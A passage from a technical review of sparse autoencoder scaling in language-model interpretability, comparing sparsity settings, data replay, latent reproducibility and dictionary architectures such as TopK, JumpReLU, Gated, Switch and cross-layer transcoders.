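For a public GPT-2 small dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, they calculate 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. This comparison slightly favors the dictionary, because it explains only 93% of the variance. For the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token sequence, they give 13,993 bits. That figure multiplies the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits that identify the latent, but their formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. This is still more than the 1,405 bits for the GPT-2 dictionary, but by a much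 smaller margin.

Description length can also show when a dictionary should split a concept into narrower ones. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version is sparser, with an L0 of 0.19 instead of 0.20, but its average message is longer, at 0.954 bits instead of 0.938. Two latents are therefore better by description length. If A and B instead occur together 5% of the time, the three-latent version takes 0.859 bits and is the better choice.

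Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries that reached the same error with different widths and L0. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries, which used more active latents, learned small fragments, while wider ones, which used fewer, learned nearly whole digits. The example is encouraging, but handwritten digits have an obvious set of parts to look for, unlike a language model's activations.

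For large language models, the criterion may not identify a practical k. Gao's formula gives two GPT-4 dictionaries the same error of 0.34. At 7 bits per value, the one with k = 128 and 131,072 latents needs up to 3,072 bits per token, and the one with k = 32 and 2.4 million latents needs about 900. Halving k again at the same error would take roughly 30 million latents and about 510 bits. The message is therefore still getting shorter at close to the width of the largest dictionaries anyone has reported training on a language model. This calculation omits the bits needed to send the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the decoder as negligible for a large enough dataset, but its size grows in proportion to the width.

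Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, raise a different objection, that the method can't find the best k for a fixed width. It compares dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error, but at a fixed width the error changes with L0.

### Evidence that the wrong k mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the subject model, and that a dictionary with a different L0 learns the wrong directions. Many papers instead plot reconstruction error against L0 and leave the choice of L0 to the reader.

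They first tested this on artificial activations with known features. In the simplest case there were five features, with two active on average. A dictionary with L0 = 2 recovered all five. A second dictionary, started from the correct solution but trained with L0 = 1.8, moved away from it. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up a component of its direction, which was negative when the correlation was negative.

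In a larger experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, a dictionary trained with an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A latent that mixes correlated features can partly reconstruct features whose own latents are inactive, so training on reconstruction error favors mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so a better starting point doesn't help.

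An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas one that was too low affected all of them. Dictionaries learned the right features when L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11, but did not fully recover when it started at 2 and rose to 11. This is a reason to begin training with a high k. Koriagin and colleagues did this for their TopK dictionaries, lowering k from 128 to its final value over the first tenth of training.

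If k is below the true number of active features, part of the low error at that k comes from mixing, and a dictionary that had found the subject model's real features would have higher error than the joint law predicts. Comparing dictionaries by error at a fixed k could then favor the wrong one.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix features share components, which makes their directions more similar, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with a range of L0 values. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks, using a few latents at a time,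 also peaked around that L0.

An L0 of 200 is far above common practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that public dictionaries very commonly have values below 100, even for large models. If Gao's formula still holds at k = 200, it gives a width exponent of 0.24 and a floor of 0.17 for GPT-4.

The evidence from language models is weaker than that from the artificial data. In one Gemma layer, similarity stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. A dictionary may also have no single correct L0. At L0 = 750, some latents appeared cleaner and others more mixed than at 200, which suggests that the best threshold differs between latents. The sweeps that located the value of 200 used only one width, so they don't show whether it would change in a dictionary of millions of latents.

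Another approach lets k vary with the input. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) assumes that the active directions are nearly at right angles, so the squared length of an activation is approximately the sum of its latents' squared values. The encoder can then add latents, strongest first, until their combined length matches that of the input. On GPT-2, this matched or outperformed TopK and BatchTopK without tuning k. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that it tends to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical, and that it adds a loss setting that may itself influence the result.

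## Data sweeps and the number of distinct activations needed

A training budget of a billion tokens can mean a billion different activations shown once or 100 million shown ten times. The laws in the previous sections treat both as the same T, the number of presentations, which counts every activation the optimizer processes, including repeats. Data sweeps separate T from U, the number of unique activations. The difference matters because stored activations take up a lot of space. One residual-stream vector from Llama-3.1 8B takes 8 KiB, so a billion take about 7.5 TiB.

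Repetition helps the optimizer fit features that are already in the data, but it can't add a feature that is missing. Koriagin and colleagues start from the probability that one is missing. If a feature is active on a share p of all tokens, and the U activations are independent samples, the chance that none of them contains it is

(1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

With p = 10⁻⁸ and U = 10⁸, the chance of missing the feature is 37%. Tripling U lowers it to 5%. Real tokens are not independent, because a rare subject tends to come up many times in a few documents. If the same feature always appeared on 20 tokens in each document that contained it, the chance of missing it with 10⁸ activations would be 95%. A dictionary also needs more than one example to learn a latent's direction and threshold, so the formula gives only a minimum for U.

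### How much repetition reconstruction tolerates

In the Llama-3.1 8B experiments described above, Koriagin and colleagues tested eight buffer sizes for each combination of the four widths and three presentation totals, for 96 runs in all. The largest buffer holds a different activation for every presentation, and the smallest holds 1/128 as many and is replayed 128 times. For every width and total, EV rose steeply with the number of unique activations and then leveled off.

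| Width | Unique activations needed, 128 million presentations | 640 million | 1.28 billion | Storage at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8–16 million | 20–40 million | 20–40 million | 153 GiB |
| 32,000 | 16–32 million | 40–80 million | 40–80 million | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 80–160 million | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 160–320 million | 1.19 TiB |

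The first number in each range is the smallest tested buffer whose EV was within 0.5 percentage points of the best for that width and total. The second is the next size tested. The storage figures are for the smaller buffer. Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB. Across the grid, replaying the smaller buffer reduces storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

At the largest total, the number of unique activations needed is roughly proportional to width, at about 1,250 per latent. Because 32 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on about 40,000 of the activations in the buffer. With too few unique activations, extra width barely raises EV. At 1 million unique activations and 128 million presentations, EV was 58.0% for 16,000 latents and 58.6% for 64,000. With 128 million unique activations, the same two widths reached 63.9% and 66.5%.

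Replay also saves compute, since the subject model processes only U tokens. The operation counts given earlier for Llama-3.1 8B imply that replay reduces total compute by a factor of about 8.6 for the 16,000-latent dictionary with 64 passes over its buffer. The factor is only 1.8 for the 128,000-latent dictionary with eight passes, because training a dictionary that wide takes nearly as much compute as producing the activations. These ratios are idealized, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

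They repeated the sweep in other settings, always with 32,000 latents:

- Layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1 8B, and middle layers of three Qwen3 models, showed the same rise and plateau.
- TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries all needed 40 million unique activations at 640 million presentations, although the JumpReLU dictionary had about 100 active latents per token and the others 32.
- Mathematical text needed 80 million and Python code 40 million.

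The plateau therefore seems to be general, but these checks can't show whether the number of distinct activations needed grows with width in the same way elsewhere. The buffer size needed also depends on the tolerance. For Python code, it is 80 million activations if EV must be within 0.25 points of the run without replay, and 20 million if EV may be a full point lower. Each configuration was trained only once, so some differences of this size could be noise.

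A more serious limitation is that EV mostly reflects common features. Koriagin and colleagues measured it on 1 million held-out tokens. A feature with p = 10⁻⁸ has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of that size, so a dictionary could miss every such feature without visibly affecting EV. A buffer large enough for EV to plateau is large enough for reconstruction, but finding rare concepts may require a much larger one.

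### A scaling law for repeated activations

To describe all 96 runs with one formula, Koriagin and colleagues convert U and T into an effective number of activations, N_eff, which discounts repeats. The method comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models on repeated text. Each activation is repeated R = T/U − 1 times after its first presentation, and the value of a further repeat is assumed to decay as e^(−r/R*), where r is the number of repeats so far. Adding up the values gives

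N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

If R is much smaller than R*, repeats are worth almost as much as new activations and N_eff is close to T. If R is much larger, N_eff approaches U(1 + R*), and further passes achieve nothing. The full law, with n for width, is

EV = E∞ − A n^(−α) − B N_eff^(−β)

R* = c n^(−γ)

With n in thousands of latents and N_eff in millions of activations, the fitted values are E∞ = 0.760, A = 0.328, α = 0.486, B = 0.440, β = 0.477, c = 103.3 and γ = 0.526. These values give a repetition scale R* of about 24 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 8 for one of 128,000. For the larger dictionary, eight passes over 160 million activations are equivalent to one pass over about 910 million fresh activations. Its predicted EV is only about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would be with 1.28 billion fresh activations.

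Fitting the law with the same R* at every width gave R* = 13.7, close to the value of about 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues found for language models. But letting R* fall with width fits clearly better, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that in language-model pretraining, too, repetition stops helping sooner when the network is large relative to its training data. With only 5 training tokens per parameter, a repeated token was worth about 0.9 of a fresh one at two passes and nothing at eight, while with 300 tokens per parameter it was still worth about 0.65 at eight.

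The typical error of the fit is about 0.5 points of EV. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted the law only to the smallest and largest totals, it predicted the runs at 640 million presentations with a typical error of 0.3 points. For the other layers and subject models, they kept the shape of the curve and refitted only its level, which reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. This is a weak test because the width term is constant at a single width.

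At 1.28 billion presentations, the law understates the benefit of width. Its EV is about 0.7 points too high for the narrowest dictionary and 0.5 points too low for the widest. Measured EV rose by 6.7 points between them, while the law predicts a rise of 5.4. Taken alone, the four best EVs at this total suggest a width exponent of about 0.37 and a ceiling of about 0.79. The published values, α = 0.486 and E∞ = 0.760, differ because the law was also fitted to the shorter runs, in which the wide dictionaries were undertrained.

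### How fast the requirement grows with width

The evidence that the number of unique activations needed grows linearly with dictionary width is weaker than it appears in the table. Each tested buffer is twice the size of the one before, so at 1.28 billion presentations the smallest sufficient buffer is between 10 and 20 million activations for 16,000 latents and between 80 and 160 million for 128,000. An eightfold increase in width therefore raised the requirement by a factor of 4 to 16, which corresponds to an exponent between 0.67 and 1.33. At 640 million presentations, the smallest adequate buffer tested grew only fourfold over the same widths, or twofold with a tolerance of one percentage point. The widest dictionary was still undertrained after that many presentations, which probably makes its requirement look smaller.

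The fitted law implies that the number of unique activations needed grows even more slowly with width. In the law, width affects the value of repeated data only through R*, which is roughly proportional to 1/√n. At 1.28 billion presentations, staying within 0.5 points of the EV without replay takes about 35 million unique activations at 16,000 latents and 93 million at 128,000, so the number needed grows with width to the power of about 0.47. For narrow dictionaries, the law underestimates the value of replay and gives a larger buffer than the experiments do.

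The n^0.65 rule for tokens to convergence is compatible with linear growth in unique activations at the widths tested, because Gao and colleagues counted presentations, including repeats. Some of their comparison dictionaries were trained for six to eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. A wider dictionary could need proportionally more unique activations but fewer passes over each. The two trends can't both continue forever, because the number of unique activations, U, can't exceed the number of presentations, T. If 1.28 billion presentations were enough for 128,000 latents to converge, the required U would equal T at about 50 million latents. Koriagin's widest dictionary was still improving after 1.28 billion presentations, so the two probably become equal at a greater width.

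All of these estimates come from dictionaries of 128,000 latents or fewer. A dictionary of 16 million latents would need about 20 billion unique activations if the number needed grows linearly with dictionary size, or 1 to 2 billion if it grows with the square root. A sweep at a few million latents would narrow this range considerably.

### Small training sets and benchmark scores

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data without replay, comparing dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. The activations came from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK dictionaries with 16,384 or 65,536 latents. In the Matryoshka type, nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own.

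Each selected activation is used once, so a smaller dataset means both less variety and less training, and this study can't separate their effects. The paper also describes the number of optimization steps as fixed across budgets, which is hard to reconcile with using each activation once in batches of 2,048.

Dictionaries trained on relatively few activations reconstructed almost as well as the reference dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction by the share of loss recovered, which is 1 if the subject model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 if it predicts no better than with the activation set to zero. In Gemma, the BatchTopK references scored 0.7 percentage points higher than the dictionaries trained on 5 million activations and 0.2 points higher than those trained on 25 million.

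This measure makes small gaps look negligible. Gao's 16-million-latent dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss on a similar scale, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. For one BatchTopK dictionary on Qwen3-8B, the unrecovered share of the loss was 1.6% with 5 million activations and 1.1% with 500 million, so the smaller dataset left nearly 50% more of the loss unrecovered.

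Other results from the Gemma dictionaries depended on the metric:

- For ReLU dictionaries, the accuracy with which a single latent identified a concept was 1.8 points higher in the references than with 5 million activations. There was no clear difference for BatchTopK.
- Explanations of latents written by a language model predicted their activity better with more data, by 2.0 points for ReLU and 3.2 for BatchTopK between 5 million and 500 million.
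- Absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover, became worse with more data. It was 9.8 points higher in the ReLU references than with 5 million activations. Koriagin's dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents also showed more absorption as unique activations increased.
- Tests that remove or change latents to alter the subject model's behavior showed no consistent trend.

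The BatchTopK comparisons are based on only four configurations, so a missing effect there is weak evidence that data doesn't matter.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether a carefully chosen subset could replace a larger random one. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This spreads the subset over more of the activation space but also favors unusually long vectors. In Gemma, the selected vectors averaged 29% longer than normal at 5 million activations and 19% longer at 50 million. The resulting dictionaries had better automated explanations in 79% of matched comparisons but recovered less of the loss than dictionaries trained on random samples.

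Part of that trade-off may come from sparsity. In one pair of BatchTopK dictionaries on Qwen3-8B, the one trained on the diverse subset had 63 active latents per token on ordinary text, and the one trained on a random sample had 86. Having fewer active latents tends on its own to raise reconstruction error, and it may make each latent easier to explain. A random sample is the safer choice for reconstruction. Nobody has tested whether the diverse subset recovers more rare features.

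### Whether more data makes latents reproducible

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can both reconstruct well yet contain different latents. The usual test for shared latents comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). It pairs the latents of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings match it to the same latent and both similarities are at least 0.7.

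By this test, the share of latents that Ghosh's smaller runs had in common with the 500-million-activation reference kept rising long after reconstruction had nearly leveled off:

| Subject model | Dictionary type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
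| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

Without the similarity threshold, agreement looks much higher. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same counterpart for 67% of latents at just 5 million activations. But two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Much of the early agreement may therefore be left over from initialization. In one of the same-index pairs, the latent in the smaller run responded to the word "average" and its counterpart to mathematical formatting.

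The table also doesn't show how high its numbers could be expected to go, because Ghosh and colleagues did not compare two references trained from different starting points. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of such runs on identical data, two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M activations from 8 billion tokens, shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The overlap rose with training time but fell as the dictionaries became wider.

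Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually learn the same latents as one trained on all of it, if training approaches the best possible solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. Runs on identical data differ, which suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that more data will make latents reproducible.

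Two studies measured how reproducibility changed with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three random starting points. They labeled a latent stable if it had a close match in both other runs and unstable if it had no close match in either. With k = 64, the share of labeled latents that were stable rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion.

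In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) extended the range to 10 billion tokens on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and k = 64. The share of latents that almost never reappeared in other runs fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%. The share that nearly always reappeared was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens. Like Paulo and Belrose, both teams trained every run on the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues acknowledge probably makes the runs easier to match.

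The remaining 8% are not simply too rare to learn. In Gerasimov's main experiment, unstable latents were active on average on 0.18% of tokens, so even 10 million tokens would contain about 18,000 examples of a typical one. Removing the unstable latents barely changed EV, while removing far fewer stable latents lowered it substantially. This helps explain why reconstruction can level off while many latents still differ between runs.

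Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs lie in nearly the same low-dimensional region of activation space, even though their directions differ. In artificial data with known features, the features confined to a two-dimensional plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while the rest almost always reappeared. When several sets of directions describe the same region about equally well, more data can locate the region more precisely without determining which directions a run will learn.

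## Matched comparisons of dictionary types

Most of the exponents so far come from TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. Another type might have a better level, meaning its error is lower by the same percentage at every width, or a better slope, meaning its error falls faster as width grows. The benefit of a better slope grows with width, so in a wide enough dictionary it outweighs any difference in level.

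### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Public dictionaries usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary type. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two public dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, one ReLU and one TopK. The ReLU dictionary had 51 active latents per token and the TopK dictionary had 32. They also had different widths, and one read the residual stream before the layer and the other after it. The ReLU dictionary had a lower squared error (0.214, compared with 0.294 for TopK), but its reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss more (by 0.142, compared with 0.114 for TopK).

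A fair comparison therefore has to hold several things fixed:

- the subject model, the layer, the site and any rescaling of the activations;
- the width, n;
- the number of active latents, L0;
- the training tokens, or the compute if one type takes more operations per token;
- the measure of error.

L0 is the hardest to match and has a large effect on the error. At 131,072 latents and k = 32, Gao's joint law predicts that 25% more active latents would lower the error about as much as making the dictionary 1.5 times as wide. A sparsity penalty doesn't set L0 directly, so researchers usually train dictionaries with several penalty weights and interpolate between them. Bussmann and colleagues criticize an earlier evaluation that instead used the JumpReLU runs closest to the desired L0, and so compared dictionaries with significantly different sparsity.

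Newer JumpReLU recipes penalize the distance from a target L0, which helps but doesn't match the target exactly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU run with a target of 360 active latents ended at 452 because the penalty weakens as L0 approaches the target.

### ReLU and TopK

Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same L0. They then varied the number of latents while holding L0 at 128, interpolating the ReLU results, and found that error fell faster for TopK as the number of latents grew. Dead latents don't explain the difference, since the ReLU dictionaries generally had no more of them than the TopK ones. The paper plots both curves but doesn't give fitted exponents.

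Gao and colleagues published a narrower comparison for GPT-4. At an L0 of 128 and equal reconstruction error, GPT-4 predicted text better with TopK reconstructions than with reconstructions from the other dictionary types. They are less confident in these runs than in their GPT-2 runs, though the results agree.

Yin's measurements of the dictionaries released with *SAEBench* make it possible to check the slopes independently. These are the dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 near 80:

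| Type | L0 at the three widths | Squared error, 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | Alive at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85, 111, 127 | 2.55 | 2.01 | 1.66 | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 84, 86, 86 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 67% |
| TopK | 80, 80, 80 | 2.07 | 1.66 | 1.42 | 90% |

ReLU has the steepest measured slope, with error falling in proportion to n^(−0.15), compared with n^(−0.14) for TopK. This slope does not reflect width alone, because the widest ReLU dictionary also has 49% more active latents than the narrowest, which independently lowers its error.

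Interpolating every error to an L0 of 127 reverses the order of the slopes, which become about 0.12 for ReLU and 0.14 for TopK. ReLU's error is then 27% higher than TopK's at 4,096 latents and 36% higher at 65,536. For Pythia-160M, the same correction at an L0 of 122 gives slopes of about 0.07 for ReLU and 0.10 for TopK, and ReLU's excess error grows from 72% at the smaller width to 87% at the larger. Each slope is calculated from only two widths, without subtracting any error floor, so it is not an estimate of the width exponent in Gao's law. The slopes still agree with Gao's finding that TopK's advantage grows with width.

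The difference in level matters more at these sizes. In Gemma, a TopK dictionary with roughly 7,000 latents would match the error of the ReLU dictionary with 65,536.

The *SAEBench* dictionaries also support the interaction between width and sparsity in Gao's law. For TopK dictionaries on Gemma, the slope rises from 0.09 at k = 20 to 0.14 at k = 80 and is about the same at k = 160.

### Why the L1 penalty raises the error

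Consider a single latent with a direction of length one that should have the value a. The L1-penalized loss for its actual value f is

(a − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Every active latent is therefore too small by λ/2, and if the directions are at right angles, each adds λ²/4 to the squared error. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect by asking how much a dictionary's reconstructions should be scaled up to minimize the error. For ReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 7B, the best factor was about 1.14 at an L0 of 28 and 1.29 at an L0 of 10. Sparser dictionaries need a larger λ, so they shrink more.

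Shrinkage could also make the slope shallower. If L0 rises with width at a constant λ, as the ReLU row in the table suggests, then keeping L0 constant requires a larger λ for wider dictionaries. Each active latent then shrinks more, which cancels part of the benefit of width. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Correcting the activation values after training closes only part of the gap between ReLU dictionaries and other types. Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents and their directions fixed, and solved for the values that minimized the error. ReLU improved more than TopK, but a gap remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test on a one-layer model, learning a new scale and offset for each latent of a trained ReLU dictionary. This accounted for only a small part of the advantage of Gated dictionaries.

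The rest comes from the latents' directions and from which latents are active. An encoder often gives a latent a weak positive value when the corresponding feature is absent. ReLU passes this value on as a false activation. Lowering the latent's offset can prevent this, but it also lowers the value when the feature is present. A threshold removes the weak values and leaves the strong ones unchanged.

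Yin and colleagues found that much of the damage can be repaired. They replaced the ReLU in finished dictionaries with a trainable curve shared by all latents, and fine-tuned all the weights on 20.5 million tokens while holding L0 roughly constant. For the Gemma dictionaries in the table, this closed about three quarters of the gap to TopK at both the smallest and the largest width. The same procedure changed the error of the TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries by about 1% or less.

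### Gated and JumpReLU

Gated dictionaries take up to 50% more compute per training step than ReLU dictionaries of the same width, so Rajamanoharan's team gave the ReLU dictionaries 50% more latents, in most cases 196,608 against 131,072. They compared the two types on MLP activations in a one-layer model, and on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at several layers of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 7B. At many of these sites, a Gated dictionary needed half as many active latents as a ReLU dictionary to recover the same share of the subject model's loss. Matching compute instead of width made little difference, because with a slope of about 0.1, 50% more latents lower the error by only 4%.

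Studies differ on whether Gated or TopK dictionaries are better. Gao and colleagues found them comparable on GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents, while Mudide and colleagues found TopK better on the same model with 24,576. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that comparisons of the two differ in how they match width, measure fidelity and prevent dead latents.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers. Every dictionary had 131,072 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had flattened. At equal L0, JumpReLU was consistently more faithful than Gated, and as good as TopK or slightly better. The main measure of faithfulness was the increase in the subject model's prediction loss, with unexplained variance as a secondary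 check.

Results for "JumpReLU" apply to a particular training recipe, not to the encoder alone. A Gated encoder with shared weights is mathematically the same as a JumpReLU encoder and differs only in how it is trained. Gao and colleagues tested a JumpReLU encoder, under the name ProLU, and found it worse than TopK. Their version used an L1 penalty, whereas *Jumping Ahead* penalizes the number of active latents and estimates the gradient for each threshold from activations close to it.

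None of these comparisons gives a width exponent for JumpReLU, since *Jumping Ahead* used only one width. *The Geometric Wall* comes closest by fitting the JumpReLU dictionaries in Gemma Scope, but those dictionaries had uneven training budgets and no matched TopK series.

The *SAEBench* dictionaries allow a rough comparison of JumpReLU and TopK. In the Gemma table, the slope is 0.125 for JumpReLU and 0.136 for TopK, but JumpReLU left more latents dead at the largest width. Measured against the number of alive latents, the slopes are almost identical, at 0.146 and 0.142. In Pythia-160M, the slopes are 0.05 for JumpReLU and 0.11 for TopK, but only 24% of the widest JumpReLU dictionary was alive, compared with 80% for TopK. Counting only alive latents changes the slopes to 0.10 and 0.12. JumpReLU's L0 also fell from 75 to 70 between the narrowest and the widest dictionary, which accounts for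 most of the remaining difference.

This evidence suggests that each alive latent is about as useful in JumpReLU as in TopK, and that the slopes differ because the training recipes keep different numbers of latents alive. The evidence is thin, because Yin and colleagues counted a latent as alive only if it fired on the evaluation text, so very rare latents could appear dead. *Jumping Ahead* reports few dead latents for JumpReLU dictionaries with 131,072 latents, so the high death rates aren't inherent to JumpReLU.

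### Switch dictionaries

Mudide and colleagues introduced the Switch SAE, which divides a dictionary into N smaller TopK dictionaries called experts. A small routing network sends each activation to a single expert for reconstruction. The encoder computes n/N values instead of n, so training takes about 12nd/N operations per token.

Mudide and colleagues trained Switch and TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, at layer 8, and compared them in two ways:

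- **Equal compute per token.** Each expert had 24,576 latents, as many as the whole TopK dictionary. With eight experts, the Switch dictionary had 196,608 latents in total. It had a lower error than TopK, Gated and ReLU at the same L0, and adding experts lowered the error further.
- **Equal width.** The experts shared 24,576 latents between them, so a dictionary with 128 experts had 192 latents in each. Switch was consistently worse than TopK, though mostly better than Gated and ReLU, and used up to 128 times less compute per token.

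In a separate sweep over sizes at k = 32, Switch dictionaries often reached the same error as TopK with about a tenth of the compute. When trained to convergence, they needed more latents in total than TopK to reach the same error, but their error fell slightly faster with width, so the gap narrowed in larger dictionaries.

The paper shows the number of extra latents only as a curve, but its results for Gemma 2 2B allow an estimate. With 65,536 latents, eight experts and k = 64, Switch explained 95.5% of the variance and TopK 96.1%. Switch therefore left about 15% more variance unexplained. At the TopK slope of 0.136 from the *SAEBench* dictionaries for the same model, Switch would need roughly three times as many latents to match TopK. Because each activation goes through only one of the eight experts, training this wider Switch dictionary would still take less than half as much compute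 per token as training the TopK dictionary.

Switch is therefore the better choice when training compute is the main constraint, while TopK is better for limiting the number of latents. Width matters more to anyone who has to store the dictionary or label every latent, since tripling the width triples both the storage and the labeling. Switch's compute saving is also smaller if the subject model has to produce fresh activations. For a 131,072-latent dictionary on the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, eight experts would cut the dictionary's own operations eightfold, but the total per token, including the subject model's operations, would fall only from about 13.4 billion to 7.8 billion.

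Part of the penalty comes from duplication. A feature that occurs in activations sent to different experts needs a latent in each. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of decoder directions had a near-copy, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with none in TopK. This duplication is too small to explain the gap on its own, since at a slope of 0.136, losing 10% of the latents would raise the error by only 1.5%. Other directions also became more similar on average, though not enough to count as near-copies, and each activation can use only the latents in its own expert, even when latents in other experts would fit better.

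The penalty also depends on the site. In layer 8 of GPT-2, with eight experts and equal width, Switch left 22% more variance unexplained than TopK for MLP outputs and 28% more for attention outputs.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole subject model. It has latents at every layer, and each latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. A single latent can therefore represent a computation spread over many layers.

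In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders with JumpReLU to trace how a model arrives at its answers. As *Cross-Layer TopK* points out, they reported a better trade-off between error and sparsity in larger dictionaries, but L0 changed with width, so their results don't isolate the effect of width. With L0 fixed, *Cross-Layer TopK* found the slope of 0.16 for width described above. The long-run exponent is uncertain because the widths span only a factor of four and the fit has no floor.

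The slope for width is similar to those of TopK SAEs, but the levels of error aren't comparable, for several reasons:

- An SAE has the answer as its input. A transcoder has to imitate a nonlinear computation with a single sparse layer, so its error includes whatever that layer can't compute.
- The targets differ. In Mudide's results for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs of the same width and k left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the residual stream and 21.8% in the MLP output. A transcoder's error should at least be set against that of an SAE for the same MLP output.
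- The k of a cross-layer transcoder has a different meaning. With an average of 10 active latents per layer in a 36-layer model, up to 360 can contribute to the last layer's output.
- Width also has a different cost. A 36-layer cross-layer transcoder has 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices. Separate transcoders for each layer would need 72 matrices in total, so at equal width the cross-layer version has almost ten times as many weights.

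Comparisons between cross-layer transcoders avoid these problems. With 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens, TopK selection across all layers left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, and a fixed k in every layer left 27.6%. At a slope of 0.16, increasing the width by about 14% would produce the same improvement.

JumpReLU left 32.2% unexplained despite having 26% more active latents than TopK. It would need about three times the width to match TopK. Dead latents account for less than half of this gap if only live ones count towards width, since 41% were dead with JumpReLU and 3% with TopK. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU SAEs at least matched TopK SAEs, so that ranking does not carry over to cross-layer transcoders with this recipe.

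The error also depends on when researchers measure it. BatchTopK left 27.0% of the variance unexplained when it selected latents across whole batches during training. This rose to 29.0% with the fixed thresholds used after training, because the thresholds were too high and the average number of active latents fell to 289.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

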